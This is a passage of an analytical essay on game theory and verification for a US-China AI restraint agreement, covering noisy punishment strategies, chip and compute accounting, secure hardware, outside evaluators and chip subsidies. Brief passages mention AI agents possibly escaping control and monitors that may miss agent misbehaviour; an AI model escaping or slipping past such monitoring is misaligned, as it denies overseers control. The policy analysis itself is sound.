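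A generous version of tit-for-tat overlooks some apparent defections. If each country ignores one in three at random, a single mistake leads to two rounds of retaliation on average instead of an endless series. But a rival that expects too much generosity will cheat. With the payoffs used so far and δ = 0.9, a country that races once gains 0.7, and retaliation in the next round lowers its discounted payoff by 1.9 × 0.9 = 1.71. The chance of retaliation must therefore be at least 41 percent to deter racing, so a country can ignore up to 59 percent of apparent defections if mistakes are rare.

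In a contrite version, a country that has raced by mistake accepts one round of retaliation without answering it, and both countries then return to restraint. *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) compared the generous and contrite versions using tournaments, simulations and theoretical analysis. The generous version did very well against players who had not adapted to noise. The contrite version did even better against players who had, because it restored cooperation quickly without letting others exploit it. A third strategy, Pavlov, which changes its move whenever the last payoff was low, was not robust.

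The noise in that study came from errors in carrying out a choice. Contrition suits such errors because the player who made one can know that it has something to make up for. In the table above, China has done nothing wrong and does not know that the United States thinks it has. It sees an unprovoked defection and retaliates, even if it would be contrite about its own mistakes. Generosity would help here, and so would telling China about the alarm.

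People seem to become more lenient when they know that mistakes happen. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had 384 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them with a one-in-eight chance that the computer would reverse a player's move. Where cooperation could be an equilibrium, players cooperated in 63 to 77 percent of rounds immediately after a partner's first defection, compared with 13 to 42 percent in comparable games without errors. The successful strategies did not retaliate against a first defection.

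### Why countries must sometimes punish the innocent

Forgiving every doubtful case would remove the deterrent. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, show what players must do instead, using a cartel whose firms have agreed to keep output low and prices high. The firms can see the market price but not each other's output, and the price may fall either because a firm has overproduced or because demand is weak.

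The firms agree on a trigger price. If the market price falls below it, they all compete normally for a fixed period and then go back to restricting output. A firm that overproduces earns more immediately but makes a period of competition more likely. With a suitable trigger price and length of competition, the expected loss cancels out the gain, so no firm overproduces.

When the price falls, the firms know that demand was weak and that nobody cheated. They start a price war anyway, because if they excused low prices, each firm would have a reason to overproduce. Once the price war begins, no firm gains by staying out alone.

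Periods of racing might therefore help keep an AI agreement going, and would not prove that it had failed. Green and Porter think that American railways in the 1880s behaved roughly this way. The estimates they cite for the rail freight cartel correspond to about one price war a year, each lasting ten weeks.

Green and Porter also note that firms do best to give up some of the cartel's potential profit, because a less ambitious agreement is less tempting to break and needs fewer price wars. Two governments might similarly agree on a looser limit on training than they would choose if each could see everything the other did.

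### How long the punishment should last

The same reasoning gives the best length of punishment in the AI game. Let f be the chance of an alarm in a round when both countries hold back (5 percent) and d the chance when one cheats (50 percent). Both countries see every alarm, but it doesn't show which of them cheated, and neither can tell from its own results. After an alarm, both race for n rounds and then return to restraint. The total value of this arrangement to each country, V, satisfies

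V = R + δ[(1 − f)V + f(P + δP + … + δⁿ⁻¹P + δⁿV)].

Multiplying V by 1 − δ gives the average value per round, v:

v = P + (1 − δ)(R − P)/(1 − δ + δf(1 − δⁿ)).

Under grim trigger the punishment never ends, so δⁿ becomes zero and v = 1 + 0.15/0.145, or about 2.03, compared with 2.5 without false alarms. On average, the countries hold back for only 20 rounds before a false alarm makes them race forever. v is this high only because early rounds count for more than later ones.

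To see whether a shorter punishment deters, let C be what an alarm costs each country, measured in the round when it sounds:

C = δ(1 − δⁿ)(v − P)/(1 − δ).

Cheating for one round gains T − R and raises the chance of an alarm by d − f, so restraint pays if

T − R ≤ (d − f)C.

The left side is 0.7. The table gives the right side (the cheater's expected loss) and the average value if both countries comply.

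| Rounds of punishment | Cheater's expected loss | Average value of restraint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 2.44 |
| 2 | 1.06 | 2.38 |
| 3 | 1.47 | 2.34 |
| 5 | 2.10 | 2.27 |
| Unlimited | 4.19 | 2.03 |

One round of punishment is too short to deter cheating, because a cheater gains 0.7 and expects to lose only 0.58. Two rounds are enough. Longer punishments also deter, but they make every false alarm more harmful. The best punishment with this alarm is therefore the shortest one that deters. When each side could see the other's moves perfectly, a longer threat did no harm as long as both complied, because neither had to carry it out.

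Some loss is unavoidable. To deter cheating, an alarm must lower each country's payoff by at least 0.7/0.45, or 1.56, and alarms occur in 5 percent of rounds even when every country complies. Compliant countries therefore lose at least 0.08 a round on average, which leaves them a payoff of no more than 2.42. The discount factor doesn't appear in this calculation, so being more patient wouldn't help them avoid the loss. Cavounidis and colleagues find the same result in their example of a prisoner's dilemma with a noisy public signal. Because the signal doesn't identify the cheater, the players can respond only in ways that harm both sides.

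### Waiting for stronger evidence

Countries can also choose how much evidence should trigger an alarm. A stricter standard produces fewer false alarms but misses more cheating, so the punishment has to be longer. The figures for the two stricter standards below are invented.

| Chance of a false alarm | Chance of detection | Shortest punishment that deters | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 2 rounds | 2.38 |
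| 0.5% | 20% | 3 rounds | 2.48 |
| 0.05% | 6% | 20 rounds | 2.49 |

Restraint is worth most here under the strictest standard and the longest punishment, because under the strictest standard an alarm is 120 times as likely when a country cheats as when it doesn't. Under the loosest standard, an alarm is only ten times as likely when a country cheats.

Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti set out this logic in *Optimal cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring* (1986). They show that the best symmetric equilibria in Green and Porter's model can be very simple. Firms need only two levels of output and a division of possible prices into two sets that tells them when to switch. Pearce, quoted in *The Green-Porter model and APS(1986)* (2005), explains that punishing mildly after a wider range of prices usually wastes value, because that range is worse at distinguishing good behaviour from bad. After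 a round of the best equilibrium, the firms therefore either restart it or move to the worst one. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti extended this "bang-bang" property to a broader class of games in *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (1990).

The advice to punish briefly therefore applies when the standard of evidence is fixed. If the countries can also choose the standard, they may do better with a strict one and severe punishments that they almost never use. But a country that cheated despite the threat would go undetected for about 17 rounds on average under the strictest standard, and two under the loosest. This delay is risky in an AI race because a country that waits for near-certainty could lose if secret racing can produce a decisive lead.

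### Evidence that points to one country

A price drop doesn't show which firm in a cartel cheated, but a suspicious data centre can be traced to one country. The other country could then race for one round while the accused holds back, after which both return to restraint. This resembles contrite tit-for-tat, except that the accused accepts punishment because of a warning sign, whether or not it cheated.

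Suppose each country has its own alarm, with the same 5 and 50 percent rates. A new alarm against a country already being penalized extends its penalty by a round, and simultaneous alarms against both countries cancel out. At δ = 0.9 this barely deters cheating, because complying is worth 24.51 and cheating once is worth 24.45. The penalized country accepts its penalty because racing would probably set off another alarm. Each country averages 2.45 a round, compared with at most 2.34 if both raced after an alarm against either.

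But the accuser now has a reason to exaggerate weak evidence or invent some, because its position is worth 25.29 when its rival has to serve a penalty and 24.51 when nobody does. Neither country should therefore be the only judge of the other's guilt.

### When each side sees different evidence

In all these calculations, both countries see the alarm, but real evidence is often private. American intelligence agencies may suspect China of a secret training run but not say so, because sharing the evidence would reveal how they obtained it.

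In *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023) model two players who take turns moving first in a stag hunt and care only about the current round. Each fears that the other may be a type that always acts aggressively, and the second mover sometimes mistakes a peaceful move for an aggressive one.

Suppose that the United States initially puts the chance that China will always race at 10 percent, and that it misreads restraint as racing 5 percent of the time. One misreading raises its estimate to 69 percent. If that makes restraint too risky, the United States races in the next round. China sees this but doesn't know why, and its own estimate of the chance that the United States will always race rises from 10 to 53 percent. If China then also finds restraint too risky, both race forever, although each would have preferred mutual restraint.

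If China knew about the misreading, it would understand why the United States was racing and would keep showing restraint until the United States read that restraint correctly. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that two players who both want peace eventually achieve it with certainty when misreadings are public, but can become trapped in permanent conflict when misreadings are private and rare enough.

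Better intelligence alone may not solve this. If the United States misread restraint only 1 percent of the time, a single misreading would raise its suspicion to 92 percent, because an error would seem less likely. In a version of the model where players remember only the most recent move against them, conflicts eventually end but keep recurring. As misreadings become rarer, conflicts start less often but last longer, so the share of time spent in conflict does not fall to zero.

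Retaliation is also harder to sustain when evidence is private. If the United States is sure that China is complying, it will treat a bad signal as an error. China doesn't know about the signal and expects restraint to continue, so retaliating would start a needless conflict. The United States would therefore rather ignore the signal, but if China expects this, it can cheat without being punished. Cavounidis and colleagues study a prisoner's dilemma where each player's signals are independent of the other's. They show that if strategies must work for every sufficiently high discount factor (the weight players put on future payoffs), permanent defection is the only equilibrium outcome. Other equilibria make a player exactly indifferent between punishing and forgiving, which requires precise knowledge of how much it values the future.

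### Making the evidence public

A third party can help even if it knows no more than the two countries. *Enforcing International Trade Agreements with Imperfect Private Monitoring* (Park, 2009) studies two countries that may secretly raise hidden barriers to trade. Without a third party, each must decide when to retaliate from its own private signals, which limits the punishments they can use. When the World Trade Organization announces its opinion, both countries see the same signal and can agree on a punishment of any length. The best arrangement is a minimal penalty that treats the two sides differently if punishments are rarely triggered, but it involves a permanent tariff war if they are triggered often. Park finds that the organisation is likely to help most when signals are fairly accurate.

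Joint AI inspections could let inspectors from both countries see the same records at the same time. A consultation body would let a country raise a suspicion before retaliating. The accused country could then show that its progress came from a new algorithm, not a secret training run. The two countries could also agree in advance which findings would justify a response, so that neither could change the standard to suit itself.

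Explanations are useful if the other side can believe them. Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2015), in *It's the thought that counts*, found that people cooperated more in noisy repeated games when they could see what their partners had intended to do. Governments can rarely see each other's intentions that clearly, and a cheater would claim to have found a better algorithm, just as an honest government might. A consultation body would therefore need access to records that could support or disprove the claim. Uncertainty also affects the negotiators who design such a body. Nelson (2018) points out in *Arms Control as Uncertainty Management* that policymakers use arms control to reduce uncertainty but are themselves vulnerable to the effects of uncertainty.

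Without such arrangements, states may have to rely on tacit bargaining, in which each tries to influence the other through its behaviour instead of diplomacy. Downs and Rocke simulate this in *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control*. One of their states is a cautious reciprocator, which answers a cooperative gesture with a smaller one. Suppose this state and its rival have each been adding ten units of arms a year, and the rival then adds only four. The cautious state responds by adding seven, halfway between its rival's four and its own previous ten.

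A rival that already distrusts this state might read the seven as nine and conclude that its gesture had failed. Downs and Rocke build some of this bias into their simulation. They consider a smaller bias historically naive and say a larger one would make tacit bargaining almost impossible. An AI laboratory's slowdown would be at least as easy to misread, since a rival might attribute it to technical trouble or a shortage of chips.

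### Violations too small to prove

Forgiveness and high standards of evidence also encourage small violations. Suppose that slightly exceeding a limit on training gains a country 0.1 a round and raises the chance of an alarm from 5 to 7 percent. With the two-round punishment, an alarm lowers the country's payoff by 2.36, so the extra risk lowers it by only about 0.05 on average, and the country still gains from the violation. The punishment would have to last six rounds to deter it, which would reduce the average value of restraint from 2.38 to 2.24. Rivals may reasonably tolerate a violation that does less harm than the longer punishment would. But if each small violation adds to a lasting lead, a series of them could eventually do as much harm as a large one.

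A violator can cheat through small violations, one at a time, which Schelling called salami tactics. Acemoglu and Wolitzky discuss a proposed remedy called a tripwire, a fixed threshold above which the other side must respond or see the whole relationship deteriorate. The tripwire works in their repeated model if both sides see the signal, both are patient, and even a slightly larger violation makes crossing the threshold much more likely. When only the responder sees the signal, it is tempted to overlook a crossing, and its rival knows this.

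More detailed evidence can weaken deterrence. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's single-round model, a defender who receives only a general warning may retaliate after every warning. If better intelligence divides those warnings into "probable" and "certain" attacks, the defender may stop retaliating after the probable ones, which gives the attacker more reason to attack. A treaty could limit this danger by specifying the response to a probable violation, such as an immediate joint inspection. It could also set its limits on things that inspectors can measure accurately, so that fewer cases are doubtful.

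## What can rivals observe of each other's AI work?

Inspectors can enforce a limit only if they can observe what it limits, and some AI work leaves almost no physical trace. An intelligence agency can photograph a data centre from orbit, but it cannot use satellite images to detect a better training algorithm or a safety test that a laboratory decided not to run.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) examined how the United States and China might check each other's compliance with an agreement, assuming that a well-resourced state might try to cheat. They concluded that most verification methods needed years of research before they could be used, but that physical access to data centres could often make up for missing technology.

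### Data centres and power use

A large data centre needs its own substation and cooling plant, so analysts can follow its construction in satellite images, planning documents and applications for grid connections. None of this requires the other state's permission. The evidence also comes early, because a site takes many months to build before it can train anything.

Analysts can use a site's power supply and cooling equipment to estimate the largest number of chips it could run. They can't tell whether that many are installed or what they are used for. A site that draws a lot of electricity might be training a new model or answering ordinary users' questions. Developers can also increasingly spread one training run over several sites, so the size of the largest site doesn't limit the size of a run. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for buildings, both because training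 can be spread out in this way and because secret data centres may be hard to find.

Intelligence agencies also intercept communications and recruit sources, so they may learn things that satellites cannot photograph. This evidence arrives unpredictably, and the agency may have to keep it secret.

### Chip stocks

Very few companies can make advanced AI chips, and counting the chips in the United States and China alone would cover about 90 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. In the simplest scheme, each state declares its chips, and foreign inspectors visit the data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed.

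Once the cameras are running, inspectors could learn of a missing chip quickly. The weak point is the first count, because every later total will be too low if a state leaves chips off its declaration or if chips are smuggled. In *Part III* of a study of security hardware for AI chips, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose an international registry of chip factories, chips and data centres, and expect national intelligence agencies to look for anything missing from it.

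Chips could also report their own location. A chip answers signals from servers in known places, and a fast answer shows that the chip is near the server. This would spare states some inspections and might reveal only the chip's general area. But the method depends on a secret key inside each chip, and Scher and Thiergart think chips need better protection against tampering before states could rely on it.

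Even a perfect count of a country's chips shows only how much computing it could do. To learn whether the country has broken a limit on training, inspectors need to know how it used the chips.

### Large training runs

In what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting, a data centre records the work its chips have done. Inspectors examine the record and check whether the unexplained time would be enough for a forbidden training run.

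A rough calculation suggests that inspectors would need nearly complete records of chip use to rule out a hidden training run. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second when training at 40 percent of its maximum speed. A training run of 10²⁶ operations then takes about 2.9 million chip-days, or 29,000 chips working for 100 days. A country with 100,000 of these chips has 36.5 million chip-days a year, and inspectors must account for about 92 percent of them to rule out one hidden run of that size. To rule out a run of 10²⁵ operations, they must account for about 99.2 percent.

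Monthly checks could uncover a 100-day run before it finished, provided the records are accurate. Inspectors could test the records by repeating a sample of the declared work and comparing the results. But the original work may contain valuable secrets, so inspectors would have to repeat it in a data centre that both states trusted not to leak them. Scher and Thiergart think this would be difficult to arrange.

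### What a cluster is computing

Inspectors who cannot read the code might infer what a computing cluster is doing from its power consumption, because different kinds of work produce different patterns. Scher and Thiergart expect this to be difficult when a state wants to mislead the inspectors, but easier if the inspectors can first see enough code to learn what honest work looks like.

They find limits on data connections more promising. In their example, 128 chips exchange data quickly among themselves, but the connection out of the group is very slow. That connection can carry the text that users receive, but not the updates that chips must exchange in a large training run. Inspectors would need to see the cables, but not the code.

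Reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from serving users. In this second stage of training, the model produces answers and receives rewards for good ones. Much of the computing therefore goes to generating text, as it does when people use the model. Scher and Thiergart focus on the first stage, pretraining, and acknowledge that agreements may later have to cover the rest.

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, would monitor each AI chip with a secure processor placed beside it. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory, compare them with the declared work and control which other chips the chip connects to. If someone tampered with the device, its enclosure would destroy the chip. A rival state would learn whether the chip had kept to the rules without seeing the code.

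Both states would have to trust the secure processor, and each might suspect the other of hiding a back door in it. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the two sides could design it together, or that each could supply its own processor for every device, and the device would lock if the two processors disagreed. They also suggest having inspectors watch the factories and take apart a random sample of finished devices. If inspectors test one device in a thousand and always recognise a compromised one, they have a 63 percent chance of discovering a batch of 1,000 compromised devices. Sampling would therefore discourage large-scale tampering, but finding small batches would require other checks.

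### Which agreement leaves the first defector least ahead?

The secure processors could support either a verification-based agreement, in which they only report what the chips are doing, or a ruleset-based agreement, in which they also block forbidden work. Aarne and Petrie compare the two with a simple model in which one state defects in secret and the other abandons restraint as soon as it finds out.

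Set R, the payoff from mutual restraint, to 1. Let u be the value of winning the race, q the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and y the chance that the first defector wins if there is no catastrophe. Losing and catastrophe both count as zero. Defecting first is then worth u(1 − q)y, and restraint lasts if

u(1 − q)y < 1.

| Value of winning (u) | Chance of catastrophe (q) | Restraint lasts if the first defector's chance of winning (y) is below |
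|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |
| 3 | 10% | 37% |

Aarne and Petrie regard the first row as reasonable and think a FlexHEG system could detect defection fast enough to keep y below 74 percent. In the last row, no system could deter defection, because even a defector whose rival responds at once has about an even chance of winning, which is already above that row's limit for y. Aarne and Petrie also write that racing is never worthwhile if q exceeds 1/u, but their inequality gives 1 − 1/u, which is 33 percent rather than 67 percent when u is 1.5.

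The verification-based agreement gives the first defector a smaller advantage than the ruleset-based agreement does. Under verification, the rival still has unrestricted chips and can start racing as soon as it learns of the defection, which keeps y close to 50 percent. Under a ruleset-based agreement, a state that found a way around the controls could race while its rival's chips still enforced the rules. A single software flaw might free many chips from the controls at once.

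But a verification-based agreement can collapse quickly, because both states have large stocks of chips that they could turn to forbidden work the same day. Aarne and Petrie note that fear of such a collapse might itself discourage defection. Their model makes agreements look somewhat too stable because it treats defeat as equal to catastrophe, and a state that would rather lose to its rival than suffer a catastrophe risks less by racing than the model assumes.

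### Algorithmic progress

Counting chips and operations is useful only if computing power is a good guide to capability. In December 2026, Anthropic published evidence that it is a poor one. Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer.

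A treaty that banned only larger training runs would therefore have allowed most of a leading laboratory's models that year, including some that advanced the frontier. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, raised a similar problem with domestic law. He said that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs could miss capable models and that Anthropic had recommended 10²⁵ since June, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. In the example above, lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ cuts the time inspectors can leave unexplained from 8 percent to 0.8 percent.

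The lower threshold would go out of date too, because better algorithms reduce the computing needed to reach a given capability. Researchers disagree about how quickly this happens. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that studies dangers from advanced AI, cites an earlier estimate of a threefold reduction a year, based on pretraining up to 2023. Its own estimate is 16- to 60-fold, for models that reach a given capability with less computing than any earlier model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts the reduction at about sixfold.

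| Reduction per year | Time until a tenth of the computing is enough |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25 months |
| 6-fold | 15 months |
| 16-fold | 10 months |
| 60-fold | 7 months |

MIRI's figure matters most for a follower that wants to match what the leader has already done. If the figure is right, negotiators would have to lower a limit on training runs about once a year to keep the same capabilities out of reach.

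The total number of chips is a better target. Researchers need chips to test new algorithms and to run the AI agents that increasingly help them, and McCandlish still considers computing power a foundation of AI research. A cap on a country's chips would therefore slow its algorithmic work as well as its training runs. But a rival couldn't tell from the number of chips how much algorithmic progress the country had made.

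Laboratories could measure progress more directly. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the pretraining loss of the company's models, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. He proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each limit only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's own figures but pointed out that loss misses whatever a model gains in reinforcement learning. IT之家 gives his comparison of OpenAI's models, in which a lower loss and a higher capability score are better:

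| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan also warned that developers could manipulate the measure once it became a limit, and might rely even more on reinforcement learning. He would combine tests of finished models with other evidence, including reports from auditors inside the laboratories. For now, rivals have to trust each company to report these loss curves accurately.

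### Unreleased models

A laboratory's best model may exist for months before anyone outside knows about it. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the length of this delay determines whether firms can keep pacing, and Anthropic's models give a rough idea of how long it is. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models that finished training in July, August–September and September–October 2026. The public learned of them on 5 November, when METR published its assessment of the company. A month later, Kaplan's charts included an internal model from November that scored well above Anthropic's best released model, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

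From 12 August to 29 October, Anthropic gave METR data on training and computing, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). This is far more than a foreign intelligence agency could expect to see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Even with this access, the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

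METR estimated that AI's help with the research explained about 80 percent of the acceleration, though it was very unsure of that number. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. A rival that watched only the size of Anthropic's training runs might therefore have missed the doubling, and could not have explained it.

Released models gave an incomplete picture too. The system card for Haiku 5.5, a released model, had put the acceleration at 1.7 times. METR's corresponding figure was 1.9 because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The blogger thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could have seen a single jump in capability followed by a return to the old pace. That reading no longer fits when the internal models are included.

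The assessment also shows how little of such evidence a laboratory may let an evaluator publish. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of what METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and describe the important missing evidence in general terms. McCandlish defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster.

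A foreign government that reads the published version learns that Anthropic has sped up and that larger training runs are not the reason. It cannot check the reasoning or judge for itself how long the acceleration will last. METR saw no sign of a major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion, and Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. Even full access would have left some questions open, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

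Secrecy was less of a problem for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined instead whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might escape control. Apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies removed nothing important to the conclusions. A company can apparently let outsiders publish much more about its risks than about its methods for improving models.

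### Safety work that a laboratory skips

A safety shortcut is often an omission, such as a skipped test, so a rival may learn of it only after an accident, if at all.

Companies' own figures provide some evidence. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that 6 percent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development in one week of July 2026 went to safety. But the company decides what counts as safety work, and one week may not be typical. The share can also fall while safety work grows, if other research grows faster. Anthropic's monitoring systems blocked about one in 47,000 of its AI agents' decisions. That might mean the agents behave well or that the monitors miss most of what goes wrong.

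Outsiders with access to private data can test such claims. METR (2026) found that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

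Both reviews came after the event, whereas an evaluator working inside the laboratory could learn of a skipped test within days. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to embed evaluators from several independent organisations to verify safety practices and report incidents. They would have access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. OpenAI has also agreed to some form of embedded evaluators, as thezvi notes in *AI #197*.

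The arrangement needs changes before rival states could rely on it. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies, though they give it access and free use of their models. That may satisfy an American reader, but a Chinese official would still be relying on a Californian organisation that works by invitation and lets the company edit its reports. China would probably want evaluators it had helped to choose, and the United States would want the same for evaluations of Chinese companies.

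Employees can reveal things that are not written down. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work well, because they have strong precedents and can cover almost any claim, from chip production to safety practice. An employee might speak up within a day or never, and is less likely to do so if they could be imprisoned for it. Employees can also be wrong. Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this estimate as very weak evidence about the company's overall pace. Interviewers will learn more by asking whether a particular test took place than by asking how fast the laboratory is progressing.

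Restraint can be as hard to observe as a shortcut. Anthropic said in November 2026 that it had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the critical newsletter Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see when training starts. It does find one reason to believe there was some delay, which is that Anthropic had mentioned one in the prospectus for its share sale, where a false statement carries legal risk. That legal risk gives investors some protection, but rivals still don't learn when the pause ends.

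### Showing enough without showing too much

Anthropic's redactions illustrate a problem that the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman identified in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). A state must open its arms programme enough to prove that it is complying, but that openness may show a rival where it is weak or how to gain an advantage over it. If even the least intrusive inspection that would prove compliance endangers the state, no agreement will be acceptable to both sides, although both may prefer restraint. Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in Iraq's weapons programmes after the Gulf War, in the great powers' rivalry between the world wars and in the Cold War.

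A state will refuse inspections if it expects the harm from what they reveal to outweigh the benefit of mutual restraint. In AI, that harm could be large. A list of data centres shows rivals which sites to sabotage, and an inspector who reads training code to confirm that it is permitted may learn how to train a better model. A state that is behind might also fear that inspectors would discover how large the gap is, which could tempt the leader to stop bargaining and race.

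One reply is to limit an inspection to a single question. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors enforced a ban on Soviet SS-20 missiles, which looked the same from outside as the permitted SS-25. The inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons coming from each missile. Inspectors can apply the same principle to AI by counting chips and checking that data connections are slow, because neither check reveals what a model can do.

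But Fujimoto and Benz point out that arms inspectors rely on physical measurements that independent experts can repeat, and that no comparable measurement reveals whether an AI system will cause harm. There is no such measurement for algorithmic progress either. An evaluator has to judge it from many kinds of evidence, as METR did, and each kind may contain something worth stealing.

Another option is to have computers check secret information and reveal only the result. One state could test another's model without copying it by using chips with a trusted execution environment, a sealed area that runs only code both sides have approved. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand an attack by a capable state.

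Cryptography could reduce the need to trust hardware. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, which proves that a particular model produced a particular answer without revealing the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The developer publishes a cryptographic commitment, which binds it to one model without revealing that model, and then attaches a proof to each answer. An evaluator could use the proofs to confirm that a company is serving the model the evaluator tested.

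FlashProve still needs about 72 to 94 times as much computing per chip as ordinary use of the same model, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). Checking an answer of about a thousand tokens (word fragments) takes around 17 seconds, so a verifier could check a sample of answers but hardly all of them. A proof also covers only the answer it comes with, so it doesn't show how the developer trained the model or whether a stronger one exists.

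### What governments could use today

The table sorts the main methods by how soon two governments could use them. The estimates for FlexHEG, connection limits and chip location come from Scher and Thiergart in 2024, and those for evaluators and cryptographic proofs date from 2026.

| Method | What it can establish | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and other intelligence | Where data centres are and how fast they grow | In use |
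| Chip declarations, counts and cameras | How much computing a state has | Possible as soon as states admit inspectors |
| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | Secret projects and skipped tests | Possible wherever employees can speak safely |
| Outside evaluators | Internal progress and safety practice | In use by invitation in American laboratories; permanent placements planned |
| Limits on data connections | That chips are not part of a large training run | Minor changes to existing technology, plus access |
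| Location reports from chips | Roughly where chips are | Better chip security needed |
| Repeating a sample of declared work | That records of training runs are true | Needs a data centre both sides trust |
| FlexHEG | That chips keep to agreed rules | Under two years to design and test one version; international trust would take longer |
| Cryptographic proofs | Which model produced an answer | Prototype |

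Apart from satellite images, the methods that governments could use soonest require a state to let outsiders into its data centres and laboratories. Methods that would protect the state's secrets mostly need more development or more trust than rivals have. An early agreement would therefore have to rely on intrusive inspections or cover only what inspectors can count from a distance or at the door. That would include chips but not the algorithms that have driven most of the recent progress.

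## Can governments restrain AI subsidies in the same way?

Governments subsidise chips and data centres, which inspectors can count. *Revisiting Strategic Protectionism in Network Markets* (Hashimzade and Sun, 2026) reports that the US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 committed $52.7 billion to domestic chip manufacturing and research. China's national chip investment fund began its third phase in 2024 with 344 billion yuan (about $47.5 billion) of state capital. The European Union hopes to raise more than €43 billion under its own Chips Act.

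The American and Chinese totals look similar but measure different things. The American total excludes a tax credit that the same law provides for chip factories. The Chinese total is capital for a fund that invests in companies and may get some of its money back.

Governments subsidise AI partly for security, because a country that buys its chips abroad can lose its supply in a conflict. They also expect research at one company to help others nearby. And a subsidy can take profit from foreign companies, which is the motive economists have modelled most closely.

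### How a subsidy shifts profit

*Strategic trade policy* (Spencer and Brander, 2008) illustrates the idea with two aircraft makers, Airbus and Boeing, in a market with room for only one. Either would earn 50 alone, but each would lose 5 if both entered. If Europe promises Airbus 6 for entering, Airbus earns 1 even if Boeing enters. Boeing therefore stays out, Airbus earns 56, and Europe is 50 better off after paying the subsidy. The promise works only if Boeing believes that Europe will keep it.

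If both governments subsidise, both firms enter and each country loses 5. But once Europe has committed to subsidising, the United States does better by not subsidising, so this game is not a prisoner's dilemma, and the government that commits first has the advantage.

A market with room for two firms does produce a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose an American and a Chinese chipmaker sell identical chips in a third country. Each decides how many to ship, and the price falls by one unit for each extra chip. Let A be the margin, the highest price any buyer would pay minus the cost of making a chip. If the firms ship q₁ and q₂ chips and the first receives a subsidy of s per chip, its profit is

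(A + s − q₁ − q₂)q₁.

Without subsidies, each firm ships A/3 chips and earns A/3 on each, for a profit of 0.111A². If the United States alone subsidises, its best subsidy is A/4 per chip. The American firm then ships A/2, and the Chinese firm cuts back to A/4 because the price has fallen. After subtracting the subsidy, the United States gets 0.125A² and China gets 0.0625A². Without the subsidy, the American firm could not achieve this by threatening to ship A/2, because with its rival shipping A/4 it would earn more by shipping only 3A/8.

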